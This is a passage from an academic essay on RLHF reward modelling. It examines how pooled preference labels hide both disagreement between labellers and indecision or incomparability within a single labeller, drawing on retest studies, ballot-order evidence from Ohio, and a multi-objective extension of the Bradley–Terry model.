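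All of this assumes that the person has no exact weights. If everyone has implicit weights that they cannot state, as a defender of revealed preference would argue, then the layout of the form is another source of error, and varying it would bring the estimate closer to their true weights.

### Hidden context as a common description

Someone who thinks a single mechanism erases both can reply that the framework of Siththaranjan and colleagues already covers both cases. The hidden context can be who the labeller is or, when one person is undecided, which priority happens to prevail. Either way, the fitted reward score ranks options by their Borda count. Flanigan and Si also suggest that their model of one person's conflicting priorities could describe a group, with different people contributing the priorities.

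This is a good reason to use the same mathematics for both, but it doesn't show that the underlying states are the same. For a single pair, we can always suppose a hidden context that fits the choice share. If the share is 5/8, we can suppose that 5/8 of the contexts favour a. This description fits decided camps, people who make mistakes and undecided people who pick at random, so its fit is no evidence for one over the others.

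With three options, the description can fail. In any one ranking, at most two of the statements "a beats b", "b beats c" and "c beats a" are true. If the distribution of contexts is the same for every pair, the three corresponding choice shares therefore add up to at most 2. Suppose that a is more accurate than b, b is warmer than c, and c is shorter than a. An undecided labeller who goes by whatever difference stands out in each pair may always choose a over b, b over c and c over a. The shares then add up to 3, which no such distribution of contexts can produce.

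A defender of the framework could let the distribution of contexts depend on the pair, so that accuracy matters in one comparison and warmth in another. The framework would then fit any choice shares, which makes a good fit even less informative. The fitted scores would still follow the average choice shares, because the proof of the Borda theorem uses only those shares. Here all three answers would get the same score. The theorem correctly describes how the shares are combined, but calling the result an election would be misleading, because the labeller never had a ranking of the answers.

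### Justifying a trade-off

Trade-offs between people and trade-offs within a person also need different justifications. According to Flanigan and Si, the main challenge between people is to define an external rule that makes trade-offs fairly, while within a person it is to learn how that person wants to reconcile them. A developer can tell the smaller of two camps that it lost a fair count, and its members can accept the procedure even if they dislike the result. It would be strange to tell an undecided person to accept option a because 5/8 of their own answers favoured it, especially if those answers depended on the form's layout.

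In an example from Halpern and colleagues, one response gives everyone a utility of 2, and another gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. The averages are equal, but someone who cares about equality will choose the first response, because the second leaves half the people worse off than the rest. Ge and colleagues consider a rule that penalizes inequality by subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation from the average. With a multiple of 0.5, the first response scores 2 and the second 1.5.

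The same numbers could also be one person's ratings of two responses by two standards, such as accuracy and warmth. The second response then does well by one standard and badly by the other, but nobody is worse off than anybody else. The person might prefer the more even response or might gladly give up some warmth for accuracy, but fairness between people isn't a reason for either choice.

Apesteguia and Ballester also think that the source of the variation should affect how economists judge welfare. They consider classical tools appropriate when people mainly differ from one another, and suggest borrowing from behavioural welfare analysis when individuals often waver. One such approach, by Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel, ranks one option above another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. For the person considering a post abroad, this ranks the higher-paid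 post above the original but does not rank either against staying near the parent. That seems right for one person. A society that applied the same standard to everyone's choices together could rank options only when people agreed, and would have to leave most controversial questions open.

Erasing incomparability seems less serious than erasing disagreement, at least when a single decision affects only the person who makes it. On the account of incommensurability that Wang adopts, preferring either option is permissible, so neither choice is a mistake, whereas an outvoted camp gets a result that its members consider worse. But training can turn a small score gap into a nearly fixed policy, which then applies to people who never saw the form. Flanigan and Si add that a record of conflict shows where a decision is morally difficult, while a record of indifference shows where there is room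 for compromise. A score from forced choices records neither conflict nor indifference.

When some labellers find two answers incomparable, their choices can also distort the count of disagreement among the others. Suppose that 20 of 100 labellers prefer a, 40 prefer b and 40 can't decide. If the undecided labellers toss a fair coin, b wins by about 60 to 40. b also wins among the labellers with a preference, but including the undecided shrinks the score gap from 0.69 to 0.41. If the undecided labellers always pick the longer answer and a is longer, a wins by 60 to 40, although twice as many labellers prefer b. Neither counting each labeller exactly once nor asking everyone again would correct this.

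## What repeated labels and reports of indecision show

Pooling labels can hide both indecision within people and disagreement between them. How much it hides of each depends on how often one person's answers to the same question vary. Few preference datasets contain this information, because developers rarely ask anyone a question twice.

### Similar prompts in two datasets

Ghafouri and colleagues used a language model to search two existing datasets for prompts with similar meanings that the same person had rated. In PRISM, people score chatbots' responses, and in PluriHarms, 100 people rate how harmful various prompts are. Both use 100-point scales. The researchers called a pair of ratings inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points, roughly one standard deviation of the shifts in a person's scores. They found that 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9 per cent) and 240 of 673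 in PluriHarms (35.7 per cent) were inconsistent. The median PRISM labeller's own rate was 56.4 per cent, so a few people who rated many similar pairs consistently probably lowered the pooled rate a lot.

A labeller may be justified in giving similar prompts different scores. The PluriHarms figure comes from only seven pairs of prompts, and in four of them the researchers consider one prompt more harmful than the other. On the three pairs they consider equivalent, 29.2 per cent of the ratings differed by more than 15 points and 16.7 per cent by more than 30. One labeller gave a harm score of 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

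In 44 of PRISM's inconsistent pairs, the prompt and response were both identical, yet the scores differed by 35 points on average. One labeller gave the same chatbot reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues classify 25 of the 44 pairs as non-attitudes and 14 as preferences that the labeller constructed on the spot. They distinguish the two mainly by topic, because people have little reason to prefer one reply to a greeting over another, but more reason to prefer one answer about whether a celebrity is a good role model. This distinction is plausible, but it rests on a judgement about the topic, not on direct evidence of the labeller's state of mind.

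Inconsistency can affect the pooled result. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the labellers gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average than the other half. Removing highly inconsistent labellers changed the majority's verdict on 18.6 per cent of the prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that unstable judgments bias the labels towards permissiveness. But part of the effect may come from the scale, because someone who rates nearly everything at 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Removing the inconsistent labellers could then also remove people who sincerely hold lenient views. It is still unclear whether removing them would improve a reward model.

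These are ratings of single items, so they don't show how often a pairwise choice would change. A labeller who scores everything 20 points lower on a bad day may still prefer the same response in every pair.

### The same choice after three days

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tests whether people prefer chatbot answers that draw on stored information about them. Ten participants returned after three days and judged the same pairs of answers again, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons (68.0 per cent). When they had first called an answer "much better", they preferred it again 73.9 per cent of the time (34 of 46), compared with 58.6 per cent for "slightly better" (17 of 29). The other 24 comparisons include reversals and changes to "about the same".

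A random utility model predicts this pattern, because a larger utility gap makes a choice more likely to recur. But the evidence for the pattern is weak, since the two rates differ by 15 percentage points with a standard error of about 11, even if all 75 comparisons are treated as independent.

A repeat rate also understates how settled preferences are, because either of the two answers can be the unusual one. If someone has a fixed 85 per cent chance of choosing one response, two independent choices match only about 74 per cent of the time (0.85² + 0.15²). Ignoring ties, the repeat rate for strong preferences fits a choice probability of about 85 per cent, and the rate for slight ones fits about 71 per cent. The researchers kept only the strong preferences for their reward model, which predicted 72.8 per cent of them, nearly as often as participants repeated their own choices.

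### Retests after two weeks

Retests of this kind are rare. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency is Key*, searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language processing and found only 56 that reported how often labellers agreed with themselves. More than half of these concerned machine translation. Most of the papers that gave the time between the two labellings repeated the items within a single session, so labellers may have remembered their first answers.

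Abercrombie and colleagues then ran their own retest, in which 16 people labelled 200 short texts twice, two weeks apart. Each of four tasks had 50 texts: spotting offensive language, classifying sentiment, deciding whether one sentence follows from another (entailment), and deciding whether a phrase refers to anything (anaphora). The table's last column shows the results of applying Apesteguia and Ballester's division of variation to the published agreement rates.

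| Task | Agreement with others | Agreement with oneself | Share of variation within persons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | 68.3% | 74.4% | 81% |
| Sentiment | 63.6% | 69.2% | 85% |
| Entailment | 58.6% | 72.6% | 66% |
| Anaphora | 76.2% | 80.5% | 82% |
| All tasks | 66.7% | 74.2% | 77% |

Across all tasks, two people labelling the same item gave different labels 33.3 per cent of the time, while one person labelling it twice gave different labels 25.8 per cent of the time. About three quarters of the apparent disagreement between people would therefore have arisen even if the same person had given both labels. Every participant agreed with themselves between 67.5 and 81.5 per cent of the time, so a few careless people don't explain the inconsistency.

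The share might be quite different for preferences between chatbot responses. The researchers chose texts that had divided earlier labellers, and only 16 of the 30 people who started the study finished it. The calculation also counts a real change of mind during the two weeks as variation within a person.

*Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation*, a 2023 study of entailment, concludes that much of the variation lies between people, because most individuals gave clear judgments. People could choose several labels for the same item, but 83 per cent of the responses contained only one. This does not necessarily contradict the earlier results, because a person can give one clear answer today and a different one in two weeks. In Abercrombie and colleagues' entailment task, people changed their label 27 per cent of the time, so a single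 clear label is weak evidence of a stable view.

Abercrombie and colleagues also hoped to learn from the two agreement rates why labels vary. They expected people to disagree with others but not with themselves on subjective items, and with both on ambiguous ones. To check this, two researchers classified the items as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. Their classifications had no significant relationship with the agreement rates, and on two of the tasks the researchers agreed with each other little more than chance would predict.

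One person's repeated labels can also differ systematically. Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, describes an expert who divided three Sumerian myths into segments and assigned each segment one of seven functions, such as "exchange" or "return". The expert labeled each myth three times, at intervals of five weeks to ten months. The boundaries were fairly stable, with a kappa of 0.47 to 0.73 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), but kappa for the functions was only 0.17 to 0.29. In two of the myths, the expert often used much the same sequence of functions but started each one a step earlier or later. Careless slips would not produce this pattern, and unfamiliarity with the categories doesn't explain it either, because the expert had devised them. However, the result comes from one person, and Shvets designed the test after noticing the pattern.

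### Ratings compared with choices

Changing the form of a question can affect the answer as much as changing who answers it. For *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) recruited 33 people from a graduate course to judge 720 pairs of responses from the Anthropic dataset, with two people per pair. Each person rated the responses separately from 1 to 5 and, at another time, chose between them or reported no preference. When the researchers converted the ratings into choices, a person's two answers matched on 60 per cent of the pairs. Two people using the choice format matched on 59 per cent.

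Part of the mismatch comes from the rating format, since someone who rates two responses 4 may still slightly prefer one. If "no preference" counts as compatible with either choice, one person's answers agreed across formats 88 per cent of the time, and two people's choices agreed 81 per cent of the time. Outright reversals were therefore less common within one person's answers than between two people's.

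The two labellers also tended to disagree about different pairs in each format. The sizes of their disagreements in the two formats had a correlation of only 0.2, and Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that difficulty depends more on the design of the task than on the pair. This is some evidence against stable disagreement, which should divide the same two people over the same responses in either format. But nobody used the same format twice, so the study can't separate the effect of the format from ordinary wavering. Abercrombie and colleagues' retest suggests that wavering alone could account for much of the difference between formats.

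### Why an answer changes

Follow-up questions can narrow down why a labeller chose a label. The table gives the typical results for a labeller who does not just repeat a remembered answer.

| State behind the first label | Same question at once | Same question weeks later | One option slightly improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | Corrects the answer | Corrects the answer | Follows the real preference |
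| Preference that later changes | Repeats the answer | Gives a new answer and keeps to it | Follows the current preference |
| Indifference | May give either answer | May give either answer | Picks the improved option |
| Incomparability | May give either answer | May give either answer | May still give either answer |
| Stable preference | Repeats the answer | Repeats the answer | Repeats the answer unless the options were close |

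Detecting stable disagreement therefore requires at least two answers from each of several people. Even then, an undecided person who answers from a fixed habit can appear to have a stable preference.

The time between repeated labels can help distinguish slips from changed minds. Abercrombie and colleagues cite a study in which labellers' agreement with themselves fell steadily as the interval grew from one week to a month. If slips were the only cause, the interval should make no difference. Changed minds would explain the decline, but so would fading memory of the first answer. Developers can also identify slips by asking labellers for their reasons. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues define an error as a label given for an invalid reason and use two rounds of labelling to separate errors from valid variation.

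### Selecting both options

We still need to distinguish indifference from incomparability. In Gerasimou's experiment with multiple selections, the options were pairs of gift cards worth £20, and one randomly drawn menu determined the prize. Anyone who had selected everything on that menu received a random option. Anyone who had selected only some of the options could choose among those, but lost money by switching to one they had left out. An indifferent person therefore loses nothing by selecting everything, while someone with a strict preference risks a worse prize. When a menu had two options, people selected both 16 per cent of the time.

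These incentives separate indifference from strict preference, but not from incomparability. On a larger menu, an undecided person has a reason to select several options, because this postpones the decision.

### Paying to choose

People sometimes vary their answers on purpose. In an experiment by Agranov and Ortoleva, cited in *Consciously stochastic in preference reversals* (Shi, Qiu and colleagues, 2024), 71 per cent of participants gave different answers to the same question although they knew they would face it three times in a row. Neither forgetting nor a lasting change of mind is a likely explanation.

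Shi and colleagues combined deliberate randomisation with small improvements. In their experiment, 175 students compared a bet, such as a 70 per cent chance of 24 yuan, with another option, often a sure payment, that varied from one question to the next. They could pay 0.10 yuan to pick an option themselves or let a computer pick one at random for free. Without the fee, an undecided student could pick at random themselves and appear to have a preference. Of the students, 77.7 per cent let the computer pick at least once, and 64.6 per cent did so at least twice within the same task.

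Randomising at more than one sure payment for the same bet suggests more than indifference. A student who is indifferent between the bet and 10 yuan should prefer 11 yuan to the bet, so exact indifference is possible at only one sure payment. The fee widens this slightly. Compared with a random pick, choosing the option the student values more gains half the difference in value on average, which covers the fee only when the difference is above 0.20 yuan. A student who has a complete ranking and doesn't mind risk should therefore randomise over a range of payments no wider than 0.40 yuan. The average range was 1.35 yuan for this bet and 4.74 yuan for a bet offering a 25 per cent chance of 80 yuan. Students who reported less confidence in their choices also tended to have wider ranges.

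This is good evidence that many people can't rank some options precisely, but the random pick doesn't measure incomparability exactly. When students had to choose between a bet and various sure payments without the random pick, 28 per cent valued the bet at an amount outside their own range. Models of incomplete preferences don't allow this, because these students had paid to avoid an option in one part of the experiment and accepted it in another. Students may also have randomised to hedge against committing to an option that might be wrong for them.

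### Undecided voters in Ohio

Even anonymous, pooled choices can reveal some indecision if something unrelated to people's preferences affects what they choose. Beresteanu and Rigotti (2025) prove this in *Identification of Incomplete Preferences* for a model in which each person assigns each option a range of utilities. A person prefers *a* to *b* only if the lowest utility in *a*'s range is above the highest in *b*'s. If the ranges overlap, the person may choose either.

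Suppose 62 per cent of people choose a. This includes everyone who prefers a, but may also include some of the undecided, so at most 62 per cent prefer a and at most 38 per cent prefer b. The undecided could make up any share of the population, from none to all of it. An instrumental variable, such as the order in which the options are listed, affects choices but not preferences, and so narrows this range. Suppose 62 per cent choose a when it is listed first, but only 56 per cent do when it is listed second. Then at most 56 per cent prefer a and at most 38 per cent prefer b, so at least 6 per cent must be undecided.

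Ohio rotates the order of candidates on the ballot from precinct to precinct. Beresteanu and Rigotti used results from Lorain County to study two 2018 elections for the state's Supreme Court, in which the ballot did not show the candidates' parties. They estimate that Donnelly received 67.5 per cent of the votes in one election when listed first and 64.9 per cent when listed second, and that Stewart received 58.0 and 54.7 per cent in the other. At least 2.6 per cent of voters in the first election and 3.3 per cent in the second were undecided, if the order affected only their choices.

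About a quarter of the people who turned out left these elections blank, compared with about 5 per cent or fewer in each of the six statewide elections that listed the candidates' parties. Beresteanu and Rigotti consider it plausible that those who abstained could not compare the candidates. If so, at least 27 per cent of those who turned out were undecided in the first election and at least 29 per cent in the second.

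In this model, "undecided" covers more than incomparability. Beresteanu and Rigotti assume that exact indifference never occurs, so the bound would also include indifferent voters who tick the first name. It would also include hurried voters who do so by mistake and voters who know nothing about either candidate. The order effect is less certain than the two figures suggest. It was small across the whole state and negative in some counties, perhaps because of differences that the researchers had not measured, which could also have inflated the effect in Lorain County.

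Developers of reward models can learn more, because they can randomise which response appears first. If the share of labellers choosing a response changed with the order, that would show that some labellers were not following a strict preference. The size of the change would give only a minimum for the share of such labellers, because undecided labellers whose habits don't depend on the order would not affect it.

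### A reward model that accepts "incomparable"

If labellers can report incomparability, the reward model needs a way to learn from it. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, extend the Bradley–Terry model to four answers: a is better, b is better, the two are equally good, or they are incomparable. Each option has a separate utility for every objective. With two objectives, let d₁ and d₂ be the amounts by which a is better than b on each. The four answers then have these scores:

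- **Prefers a:** (d₁ + d₂)/2
- **Prefers b:** −(d₁ + d₂)/2
- **Indifferent:** α
- **Incomparable:** β + γ|d₁ − d₂|/√2

The probability of each answer is proportional to the exponential of its score. The numbers α and β determine how readily a person reports indifference or incomparability, and γ determines how much a conflict between the objectives matters. For example, the objectives could be accuracy and warmth, with α = 1, β = 0 and γ = 0.5.

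| Gap in accuracy | Gap in warmth | Prefers a | Prefers b | Indifferent | Incomparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 84% | 0.2% | 11% | 4% |
| 0 | 0 | 17% | 17% | 48% | 17% |
| 3 | −3 | 8% | 8% | 21% | 64% |

A Bradley–Terry model that added up the two gaps would predict an even split in both of the last two rows. The extended model predicts different results for them because the gaps in the last row have opposite signs. The extended model becomes the ordinary Bradley–Terry model when there is a single objective and only the two preference answers.

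Reports of indecision helped Flanigan and Si's simulated learner, but Drago and colleagues prove limits on what a learner can infer from them. With enough varied comparisons, the answers determine the sum of an option's utilities. With two objectives, they also determine the separate utilities, but not which objective is which or how large the conflict between them is. With three or more, infinitely many sets of utilities fit the same answers, so a learner could know that someone is torn without knowing which considerations are in conflict.

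A model with several objectives is also harder to fit. The likelihood of an ordinary Bradley–Terry model has a single peak, at least when the scores are free or linear in fixed features. Drago and colleagues prove that a model with several objectives can't both keep the mathematical property that guarantees a single peak and predict the natural answer in clear cases of preference, indifference and conflict. A fitting algorithm may therefore stop at a solution that isn't the best. Their procedure avoids this for two objectives, but the developer must still know the number of objectives in advance.

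In the model, an answer of "incomparable" means that objectives conflict. Drago and colleagues acknowledge that people may also give this answer because a question is ambiguous or they lack information, but they set those cases aside. Their only demonstration uses a simulated grid world, so it doesn't show how human labellers would use the four answers.
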